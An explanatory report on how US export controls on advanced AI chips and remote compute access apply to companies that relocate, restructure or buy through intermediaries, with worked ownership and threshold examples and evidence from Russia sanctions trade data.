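# Can controls on access to frontier AI models survive corporate relocation and intermediary jurisdictions?

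## Access to frontier models, and what changes when a company moves

Governments and AI companies use laws, licences and contract terms to try to keep firms from certain countries from using the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The United States has gone furthest with these controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls, whose main target is China. Almost all controls on access to frontier models depend on knowing who a customer is and which country it belongs to. A company can change both by moving its head office to Singapore, buying through a Malaysian trader, or starting again under a new name. How much a control can still do after that depends on what it restricts and who can see the customer.

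### Weights, API access and computing power

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on suitable machines without the developer's help or knowledge. At first only the developer has the weights, so a control on them applies to the developer and restricts publishing them, sending them abroad or storing them carelessly.

Most customers never receive the model's weights. They have API (application programming interface) access, which means their software sends requests over the internet to a model running on the provider's machines and receives the answers. The provider can refuse further requests at any time, whereas a seller of goods loses that kind of control on delivery.

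A firm can own or rent the specialised AI chips that provide computing power. If it buys them, the seller has little control over them after delivery. If it rents them, the cloud or data-centre operator keeps the chips and the customer logs in from wherever it is. Renting chips gives more freedom than API access, because the customer can train its own model or run weights it already has.

US export law has long distinguished between transferring something and letting someone use it remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the distinction to a January 2009 BIS opinion, which held that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules. BIS repeated this in 2014. It took a similar view of software. A company that put a program on a US server and let foreigners use it there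 had exported nothing, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Offering the same program for download abroad was an export. By the same logic, giving foreign users API access to a model is not an export, but sending them a copy of the weights is. A Chinese firm could also rent chips in a third country that it would have needed a licence to ship to China, a gap that BIS narrowed in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

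### From chip maker to end user

Several companies may stand between Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and the engineers who use its advanced chips. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build the servers that house its chips, and that those companies sell the servers to data-centre operators directly or through intermediaries. The operator then rents capacity to cloud customers, but the engineers who use that capacity may work for yet another firm, the end user.

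Nvidia knows the server maker well, but it knows the data centre only if the server maker names it or the operator deals with Nvidia directly. The server maker sees the company that signs the purchase order and a delivery address. If that company is a distributor, the server maker has only the distributor's word about where the machines go next. The distributor knows the operator that takes delivery, but has no reason to know the operator's tenants. The operator sees more than anyone before it in the chain, including the contract, the payments, the number of chips in use and the network addresses from which people connect. It still may not know whether its customer is using the capacity itself or reselling it. A reseller may know the end user's name and have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

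So each party can observe one neighbour directly and must rely on documents for the rest. *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, in Tom's Hardware, says a seller can track its immediate customers and perhaps the buyers after them, but that following the goods to the end user would cost too much and might drive legitimate clients away. These obstacles are more about money and willingness than about what is possible, and a legal duty can change them. But even a government can lack information about the goods. During Singapore's 2025 investigation of a suspected fraud over servers, the minister K. Shanmugam would say only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips", Fortune reported.

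Chains of this kind carry large volumes. PC Gamer reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips travelled, with 32 server racks reaching a Chinese user through an Indonesian telecoms provider.

Regulators have begun to require companies to pass information back up the chain, since this does not happen automatically. A January rule from BIS (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote end users who are located in any of eight places, including China and Russia, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The accuracy of that list depends on the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that the company receiving the chips must also run, in which a seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product.

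### Where a company belongs, and to whom

Several facts can tie a company to a country. Its place of incorporation is the place whose law created it, and incorporating often takes only a form and a fee. Its headquarters is where its management works. Its legal owners are the people or companies named in its share register. Its ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data*, from GLEIF, the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, defines the parent more precisely as the highest company that prepares consolidated accounts, which combine its own figures with those of its subsidiaries. Companies in that system report their parent, but they may decline for a set of accepted reasons.

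A beneficial owner, by contrast, is always a human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if its papers name someone else. Under *Beneficial owner* in the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook, only a natural person qualifies, and a company can have several. Data on parent companies therefore do not identify beneficial owners, a limit that Open Ownership's *Mapping Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation data* acknowledges in the GLEIF records. Control is broader than ownership. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation defines it, in *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024), as the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions within the company.

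In a simple group these facts all point to the same country, but two layers of holding companies are enough to make them point to different ones. Suppose an operating company in Malaysia wants to rent AI chips. A holding company in Singapore owns all its shares. A second holding company, incorporated in the Cayman Islands but managed from Shenzhen, owns 60 per cent of the Singapore company. A founder in Shenzhen owns 40 per cent of the Cayman company, and an agreement with the other shareholders lets her appoint most of its directors.

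The customer is then Malaysian by incorporation, and its legal owner is Singaporean. Its ultimate parent is a Cayman company with a Chinese headquarters. None of this names the founder. To find her through her shares, a seller in the EU would apply the method in *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024), which multiplies the stakes along the chain and looks for a result of 25 per cent or more:

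0.40 × 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.24

Her 24 per cent stake falls just short of the ownership threshold, but she is still a beneficial owner, because *Article 51 Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024) requires a separate search for control by other means. She chooses the board of the Cayman company, which holds a majority of the Singapore company, which in turn owns all of the Malaysian one. A seller who asks only for share percentages will miss her, because her control appears in the shareholders' agreement.

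Suppose the Cayman company moves its managers to Singapore. No shares change hands, and the founder still decides everything she did before. A headquarters test covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, so after the move there may be nothing in China for the test to apply to. A beneficial ownership test has the same result before and after the move, although a seller cannot tell from the founder's name alone whether the rule bars her company.

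How to calculate indirect ownership is open to dispute. In 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) how to treat a chain with stakes of 100, 100, 50 and 50 per cent. Multiplying the stakes gives exactly 25 per cent. The directive then in force required more than 25 per cent, so the chain had no beneficial owner by this method, although in the firm's view "real control is obvious". One alternative the firm put forward, the rolling test, requires only that each link exceed 25 per cent, and would make the Shenzhen founder a beneficial owner. The EBA's website still lists the question as "under review", but the 2024 regulation in effect adopts multiplication and lowers the threshold to 25 per cent or more. The law firm's chain meets that threshold, but the founder's shares still fall below it.

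American sanctions law counts ownership in another way. Under the 50 Percent Rule of OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, if a blocked person owns half of company A and company A owns half of company B, then B is blocked too, even though multiplying the stakes gives only 25 per cent. The founder's 40 per cent stake would fall below the threshold at the first link. For AI computing, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify every beneficial owner, and cited a US definition that would include the founder because it covers anyone with either substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership.

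Some features of a company should make a seller check it more closely. The annexes to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) list nominee shareholders (people who hold shares in their own name for someone else), a structure too complex for the business, and incorporation in a place where the company has no real activity. These are reasons to ask questions, though plenty of honest multinationals would show one or two of them. The concern behind the list is anonymous shell companies, which have little or no business of their own and hide the people behind them. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, names sanctions evaders among the users of such companies in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023).

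### The moves open to a restricted company

Most ways a company can respond to a control are ordinary business acts. When such an act is unlawful, the reason is usually an accompanying false statement or the lack of a required licence.

| Move | What it changes | Lawful in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Relocating the headquarters | Where management works, sometimes also the place of incorporation | Yes |
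| Using a foreign subsidiary | The buyer's name and country, but not its ultimate parent | Yes, though the purchase may still need a licence |
| Forming a new company | The name and the record; people and business may carry over | Yes, unless it serves to conceal a barred buyer |
| Buying through an intermediary | The party that the seller deals with | Yes, if the seller learns the true end user and any required licence exists |
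| Renting remotely | Who possesses the chips | Often; since November 2026 some large-scale supply needs a US licence |
| Using someone else's account | The name that the provider sees | Seldom: it usually breaches the provider's terms, and deceit may make it an offence |

Setting up a foreign subsidiary is the move lawmakers have most plainly anticipated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the US licence requirement for advanced chips applies to a company anywhere in the world if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country. A new company is harder to control because it is not yet on a list of barred names. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Sugon, a Chinese firm under US restrictions, and Nettrix, a new firm set up to acquire Nvidia chips.

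Companies also combine these moves. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and investigators suspect it of smuggling chips to China as well, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Trade diversion and evasion

Economists use "trade diversion" for a shift of trade to other partners after a barrier goes up, which can be wholly lawful. Evasion means getting a controlled good or service to a barred user in breach of the rule, for instance by re-exporting it through a third country. Officials also use "diversion" to mean evasion, as BIS does when it writes that Malaysia and four other countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

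A rise in sales to a third country can include both lawful trade and evasion, as a hypothetical example shows. Before a control, country A sells 100 AI servers a year to country B and 20 to country C. Afterwards it sells none to B and 80 to C, an increase of 60 for C. Of those 60 servers, 20 serve customers in C and its neighbours who used to rent capacity in B, which is lawful trade diversion. Another 25 are sent on to B without a licence, which is evasion. The other 15 stay in C, where firms from B rent them over the internet, and whether that is lawful depends on how the rule treats remote use.

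A's export figures show only the total rise of 60. An analyst who attributed all of it to smuggling would overstate the smuggling by a factor of 2.4, since only 25 servers were smuggled. Checking C's own exports would reveal those 25 but not the 15 rented servers, which never left C.

The example also shows three separate ways a control can survive a company's move. It may still let a seller or an official identify the barred user by connecting the new name to the old firm. It may still make access more expensive or less useful, through an intermediary's margin, delays, worse equipment or the risk of losing access halfway through a project. Or it may still deny some or all access. Firms in B once had 100 servers and can now use 40, so the control has denied them 60. If they pay a third more for each of the 40, it has also raised their costs. But if nobody can identify the firms using those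 40, the authorities have no one to act against when the number starts to rise. A control can also leave a user identifiable without denying it any access, if the seller has no duty to stop supplying it.

### What physical goods can and cannot teach

Much of the best evidence on how companies get round controls concerns dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, particularly those that reached Russia through third countries after 2022. Somebody normally files a declaration each time physical goods cross a border, so C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, could trace advanced chips through trade data and government records. It cited reporting by Bloomberg and The New York Times that Megaspeed imported 4.6 billion dollars of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS considered its figures for diverted chips almost certainly too low because they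 covered six months of government records and included only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

A remote session leaves no customs record. A Malaysian import declaration can show that a rack of servers arrived, but not that an engineer in Shenzhen later logged in to it. The operator holds the records of that login (account details, payments, network addresses), and a customs office has no routine access to them. In announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described it as bringing the protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. The law can treat the two alike, but enforcing it against remote access requires evidence from operators rather than customs offices.

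Remote access can also be cut off after a violation is discovered, whereas a smuggled chip goes on working for years whatever the seller later finds out. An operator or model provider that discovers the true owner of an account can close it promptly. The customer then keeps only the answers it has already received or the weights of a model it has trained on the rented chips. Figures from goods may therefore overstate both how easy remote controls are to monitor and how hard violations are to correct.

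## Which companies US export rules reach

US export law applies to goods, so a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American technology stays under BIS's rules wherever it later goes. Three kinds of event can require a licence: an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. Apart from the chip itself, whether a licence is required depends mainly on four facts about the customer: where it takes delivery, its name, its owner and where it is headquartered. A company that moves or starts again as a new company can change some of these facts far more easily than others.

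### Location and name

The simplest test is the destination. BIS puts countries under a US arms embargo in Country Group D:5. There are more than 20 of them, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. For export purposes China includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules name Macau separately. A seller needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to any of these places, whoever the buyer is. A delivery address is easy to check, but also easy for a buyer to change. Until November 2026 a buyer in Kuala Lumpur passed this test even if everyone running it worked in Shenzhen.

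BIS responded by extending the licence requirement to sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil from 19 November 2026. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Sales to customers with a US headquarters, or a US-headquartered ultimate parent, are exempt if they are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports must be monthly. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a Malaysian bank for its own use, but not to supply an American cloud company building in Malaysia.

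A licence requirement allows exports with approval, so officials can examine the buyer before the goods leave. This matters most when a trader has no history. But the five-country list has the same weakness as the one it extends, since a trader can set up in a sixth country. BIS hopes to discourage governments from allowing this, and warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

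The Entity List names foreign persons that the US government judges a threat to national security or foreign policy, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. Sellers can search it in seconds. A listed company stays on the list if it moves from Shenzhen to Singapore, but a new company with the same engineers and customers is not on it until officials add it. A seller that knows the new company is buying for the listed one still needs a licence, although a search of the list will not reveal the connection.

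### Counting the shares of listed companies

BIS tried to close part of this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. The rule, published as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025), automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company, in any country, that was at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed entities. An affiliate that objected could ask BIS to modify the relevant entry. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS expands entity list controls to all unlisted foreign affiliates* explains that direct and indirect stakes both count, alone or combined, and that the affiliate faces the same restrictions as its listed owner.

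Suppose one listed company owns 35 per cent of a chip buyer and another listed company owns 15 per cent:

35 + 15 = 50

The rule covers the buyer even if the two owners have never coordinated. If either sells one percentage point to an outsider, their combined stake falls to 49 percent and the rule no longer covers the buyer.

Indirect stakes take one more step, because the count restarts at each level of ownership, as it does under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule. Say that the 15 per cent stake belongs to a holding company, and the second listed company owns 60 per cent of that holding company. The rule then covers the holding company, so its whole stake in the buyer counts and the total is still 50. Multiplying the stakes along the chain would give a different result:

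35 + (0.60 × 15) = 44

If the listed company then cuts its share of the holding company from 60 to 40 per cent, the rule no longer covers the holding company. None of its 15 per cent stake in the buyer counts, and the buyer's total drops to 35 per cent. The buyer's own share register does not change, so a seller that reads only that register would miss such a change, whether the total fell or rose.

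Sellers often know that a listed company owns part of a buyer but not how large its stake is. The Affiliates Rule addressed this by adding Red Flag 29 to BIS's published warning signs. A seller that knows of a listed owner must find out the size of the stake, and if it cannot, it needs a licence or an applicable exception before going ahead. This duty begins only once the seller knows that a listed company has a stake, and a nominee shareholder can hide that from the seller.

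The rule applied for about six weeks. BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that China at the same time extended the suspension of its own measures, including export controls on 16 American entities, for two months after a video call between senior officials the previous Friday.

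For now, the Entity List does not cover a company merely because a listed company owns all of it. Of the four tests, the ownership test is the hardest to avoid by changing both name and address, but the United States has suspended it alongside Chinese concessions. Companies planning a restructuring cannot know whether it will apply in February.

### The headquarters test

Advanced chips have a separate safeguard that does not depend on listing companies by name. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, introduced the headquarters test for these chips, with the D:5 countries and Macau as the restricted places. BIS later corrected the passage on licence exceptions by adding the words "wherever located", so that sales to covered companies abroad could use only a short list of exceptions. A new company in Penang falls under the test if its parent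 is headquartered in Hangzhou, even if officials do not know the company exists.

For about a year, companies were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful AI chips. BIS puts these chips in categories ending in ".a" and a less powerful tier in categories ending in ".b". The 2023 rule placed the headquarters requirement for both tiers in one section of the regulations. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new control on model weights. It moved the headquarters requirement for the ".a" chips into a different section, as part of that system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Some sellers then wondered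 whether the older headquarters requirement for ".a" chips had lapsed too, because it was now part of that rule.

For a year, this doubt applied only to the more powerful chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* points out that the requirement for the less powerful ".b" chips had stayed in its original section throughout.

BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the headquarters requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule's new requirements had never covered it. This is a sound reading of the text, and Baker McKenzie agrees that non-enforcement in effect meant a return to the 2023 requirement. But BIS published the guidance a year late, and Crowell & Moring describe it as a response to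 confusion in the industry. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips went to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in the meantime.

Chips delivered in that year may well still be running. The guidance allows "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing the advanced chips they already have until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) note that BIS did not define the term or say when it would issue further guidance. They also warn exporters against treating the non-enforcement policy as a general safe harbour. Commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, advises companies that read the policy too generously to review their recent sales.

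The test depends heavily on the word "headquartered", which the guidance uses throughout but does not define. In most cases, such as Alibaba and Nvidia, the location of the headquarters is clear. But a company that relocates may have a registered office and board in Singapore, a chief executive who spends most of the year in Beijing, and a workforce that never moved. The guidance does not rank these conflicting facts or specify how long a company must have been in its new home.

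In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about whether a lawsuit belonged in federal or state court, the US Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", the place from which its officers direct, control and coordinate the business. This is normally the headquarters, but an office where the directors merely hold their meetings does not qualify. If BIS took the same approach, opening a nominal office in Singapore would not change where a company is located under the rules, but actually moving its senior managers there probably would. The BIS guidance does not adopt this test or any other.

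The commentary on Mondaq recommends that sellers identify the customer's parent and headquarters before shipment, as part of ordinary screening. The customer's own declaration is the easiest evidence to get and the least reliable. Annual reports, tax residence, directors' home addresses and the place where executives sign contracts are harder to fake, but a private company does not have to publish most of them.

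### Rented computing power and section 744.24

All of these tests originally applied to the delivery of a chip, and under BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, renting one was not covered. In January 2026 BIS required some chip recipients to check their remote users, but only as a condition of licences for H200-class chips.

The rule of 19 November 2026 goes further, though it is still formally a control on goods. Its new section 744.24 requires anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies covered by the headquarters test. Indirect supply counts too, so the requirement still applies when the data centre's operator reaches the Chinese user through a reseller. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the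 law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services but does not wholly overturn it.

BIS applies the restriction to data centres "wherever located", and whether it applies depends on where the tenant is headquartered. Johnson's report misreads it as a restriction on data centres inside embargoed countries. The restriction still requires an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia that have never left the United States.

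In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that a fact is highly probable as well as certainty, and officials may infer it from a seller's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A server maker therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who a data centre's tenants are when it has reason to suspect the answer. But a seller that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies has no knowledge and needs no licence under this section. BIS tries to raise the standard by requiring robust due diligence, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries.

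The duty continues after the sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. If an operator buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, their end use changes even though the chips stay where they are. That change is an in-country transfer and needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in the original export. It also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement.

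Data centres that already served such customers before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat may be more effective than a fine against foreign operators, because they depend on a steady supply of new American chips, which Washington controls directly.

The rule also applies the headquarters test to chip production. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer overcomes that presumption. The rule gives some designers fewer ways to do this, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are located. Without that change, a Chinese-run design company in a third country could have ordered its own chips from a foreign factory instead of renting Nvidia's.

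### How many chips the threshold allows

Section 744.24 applies only above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, and the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, calculate an aggregate by adding up the TPP of every chip. Nvidia rates the H100, its leading AI chip of 2023, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, leaving aside a technique that skips zeros:

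1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 757 H100s stay below the threshold and 758 exceed it. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second × bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300, in 72-chip racks | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

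Three full racks of B300s, or 216 chips, exceed the threshold. They take up only a small part of a modern data centre, so the section covers far more than the giant clusters used for frontier models.

A tenant below the threshold can still train a useful model, or adapt and run a strong one whose weights are already public. If it ran 757 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed (989 trillion operations per second for each chip), it would complete about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little under a quarter of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

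A buyer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting an order between sites. Two sites with 400 H100s each provide 6,332,800 units per site, well below the limit, but 12,665,600 together. The rule adds them up if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Data centers run by independent operators in different countries would ordinarily fall outside that description. A tenant could rent from two such operators, and neither would necessarily know about the other. The tenant would find it harder to train one large model across both sites, but it could easily run two separate experiments or serve two sets of users.

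It also matters whether the operator adds tenants' use together or counts each tenant separately. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" with a restricted headquarters and in another to computing power for "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would use 1,583,200 units apiece and 15,832,000 in total, which exceeds the threshold if the operator has to add them together. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the aggregation method. BIS has invited comments until 19 January 2027.

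### The dispute over the November rule

BIS calls the control on renting advanced chips "a logical extension of existing controls", because it already required a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns, and BIS fears that such models could help to develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Its announcement therefore presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

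The rule also has limits, which partly address the criticism that it overreaches. Officials will consider applications case by case, small users fall below the threshold, and commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. The exemption for recommender systems may be difficult to enforce, because the same cluster can rank videos and train a language model. To tell the two apart, an operator would have to know what its tenant's programs do.

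Overreach remains a serious objection. A Malaysian company that rents computing power to a Chinese customer must apply to Washington for permission, even if Malaysian law allows the contract and the company has never dealt with an American seller. The worldwide scope is deliberate, since a control that ended at the first resale would be useless against intermediaries, but it makes foreign companies do much of the checking at their own expense. A cautious operator may turn away any customer with Chinese founders, including companies the rule does not cover.

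A related complaint is that the rules are vague. An operator has to judge where a customer has its headquarters, whether two sites form a unified whole and how much checking counts as robust. A large American cloud company can pay lawyers to answer these questions and can ask BIS, but a small operator in Johor has to guess, and whether its guess was reasonable may come up only after something has gone wrong.

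Morrison Foerster's sharpest criticism is that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The disagreement may stem from BIS's description of the existing licence requirement as covering chips "for" entities headquartered in restricted countries. Read broadly, that could include chips a data centre bought to serve a Chinese tenant. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support a narrower reading, and an operator that relied on them had good reason to think its contracts were lawful. The case for penalising such an operator now is much weaker than the case for regulating its future purchases.

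BIS issued the rule without prior notice or public comment, which the 2018 act permits, and its announcement attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The authorship could matter when a term is unclear, because the officials who answer questions about it may not be the people who chose it, but it does not change what the rule requires. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

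### One company under every test

The tests can give very different results for the same company, as in the hypothetical case of Lantern, an AI developer. Its ultimate parent company is in Singapore, where it has a registered office, a board and a finance team. Founders from China hold 45 per cent of the shares, a Chinese company on the Entity List holds 30 per cent, and an American investment fund holds 25 per cent. Most of the engineers work in Beijing. Lantern wants to use 800 H100s, with a combined TPP of 12,665,600.

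| Test | Result for Lantern | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Licence needed for delivery to Singapore; none for delivery to Germany | Choosing another country |
| Name | No licence, because Lantern is not on the Entity List | BIS adding Lantern to the list |
| Ownership | No licence: the listed stake is 30 per cent, and the rule is in suspension | Listed owners reaching 50 per cent after the suspension ends |
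| Headquarters | No licence if Lantern's managers really run it from Singapore | Evidence that they run it from Beijing |
| Remote access | The same as under the headquarters test, since 800 H100s exceed the threshold | Renting 757 or fewer, or a finding that the headquarters is in Beijing |

If Lantern's true headquarters is in Singapore, the 800 chips need a licence if Lantern buys them for Singapore but not if it buys them for Frankfurt. The American fund's 25 per cent stake does not exempt the Singapore purchase, because the exemption there requires a US headquarters. Lantern could also rent the chips from an operator in Malaysia without falling under section 744.24, and its engineers could use them from Beijing. The operator would normally have needed its own licence to bring the chips into Malaysia, unless it has a US headquarters.

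If the headquarters is in Beijing, Lantern needs a licence for delivery in either city. The Malaysian operator needs one too if it knows the facts. Moving the chief executive and two or three senior colleagues could be enough to change whether a licence is needed, as with the Cayman company managed from Shenzhen.

Chinese holders own 75 per cent of Lantern, but no test adds the founders' 45 per cent to the listed company's 30. The Affiliates Rule counts only listed owners, and the founders are not listed. If the founders sold 20 per cent of Lantern to the listed company, that company's stake would reach 50 per cent, and Lantern would come under the Entity List once the suspension ended. If the listed company then acquired a clear majority, it would become Lantern's parent, and the headquarters test would apply even during the suspension, wherever Lantern's managers worked.

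The due diligence that BIS expects under the November rule should at least reveal the 30 per cent stake, since a company in China holds it. It should also reveal the founders' shares if the founders live in China. BIS's summary of the rule gives no percentage at which such ownership would amount to a Chinese headquarters. One careful operator could therefore accept Lantern because of its board minutes and Singapore tax returns, while another could reject it because its founders and engineers are in Beijing.

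## What trade statistics show about dual-use goods sent through third countries

The fullest evidence on how much of a restricted good reaches a barred buyer without the required licence concerns Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, 45 jurisdictions, including the EU countries, the United States and Japan, adopted sanctions on it. China, Türkiye and most of Russia's other neighbours kept trading with it. Customs offices in most of these countries continued to publish trade data, so economists could trace the banned goods through third countries.

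German exports to Kyrgyzstan in 2022 and 2023 were 7.7 times their 2017–21 average after adjusting for inflation (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*). An increase that large suggests evasion, though part of it could be trade diversion. For example, a Kyrgyz shop that once bought German goods from a Moscow wholesaler may now order them directly.

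### Separating evasion from lawful trade

Economists deal with this problem by comparing sanctioned goods with other goods, and suspect countries with the rest of the world. Suppose EU exports of bearings to Armenia grow to 2.4 times their old level after the sanctions, while exports of coffee, which no sanction covers, grow to 1.6 times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.5, and removes any growth in Armenian demand that affects all goods alike. But perhaps bearings were outselling coffee everywhere. If EU exports of bearings to the rest of the world grew to 1.2 times their old level and exports of coffee stayed flat, the calculation becomes:

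(2.4 ÷ 1.6) ÷ (1.2 ÷ 1.0) = 1.25

The remaining 25 per cent is the growth specific to sanctioned goods sent to the suspect country after the sanctions began. This estimate is called a triple difference because it compares periods, products and countries at once.

Chupilkin and colleagues ran this comparison on monthly exports from January 2017 to December 2023, using the six-digit product codes that customs offices share worldwide. EU sanctions covered at least part of 2,182 of those codes by the end of 2022, from navigation instruments to ski suits. The suspect countries were Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, the Eurasian Economic Union. The estimating equation is:

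log(Exports_pit) = β × (Post_pt × Product_p × Country_i) + α_pi + α_pt + α_it + ε_pit

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exports_pit | The value of product p that the EU and UK, counted as one exporter, send to country i in month t |
| Post_pt | 1 from the month after sanctions reach product p, and 0 before |
| Product_p | The kind of sanctioned good (dual-use, industrial or luxury), with unsanctioned goods as the baseline |
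| Country_i | Russia or the group of three neighbours, with the rest of the world as the baseline |
| β | The extra change, in logarithms, for that kind of good and that destination once sanctions apply |
| α_pi | An allowance for how much of product p country i normally buys |
| α_pt | An allowance for anything that affects product p everywhere in month t, such as a price rise |
| α_it | An allowance for anything that affects all of country i's purchases in month t, such as a boom |
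| ε_pit | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

For the three neighbours, the paper summarises β as extra exports of 20 to 45 per cent. Those figures are logarithmic. Converted exactly, they are 27 per cent for luxury goods, 38 per cent for dual-use goods and 54 per cent for industrial goods. The paper reports no such gap before the war, but one appeared in April 2022 and widened until the end of the summer, so traders needed two to four months to set up new routes.

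The term α_it makes this estimate cautious. If Russians had started buying everything through Kazakhstan, sanctioned or not, α_it would absorb the general rise and β would measure only the additional growth in sanctioned goods. The product codes make the estimate less cautious, because a whole code counts as sanctioned if the ban covers any part of it. For example, the EU banned champagne but not prosecco, and both count as sanctioned because they share the code for sparkling wine.

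The result for dual-use goods is also less certain than the headline range suggests. The main estimate uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so it leaves out every month in which a country bought none of a product. With a method that keeps those months and gives large flows more weight, the extra growth in dual-use exports shrinks to about 5 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Industrial and luxury goods still show a clear increase. European dual-use goods may therefore have been rerouted through these countries in many small consignments.

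The evidence is stronger for the next leg, from the three countries to Russia. Compared with unsanctioned goods, exports of sanctioned dual-use goods on this leg rose to about three and a half times their expected level, and both methods give this result. Some of those goods may have come from China or Türkiye, which also sold more to the three countries.

### Goods that never arrived

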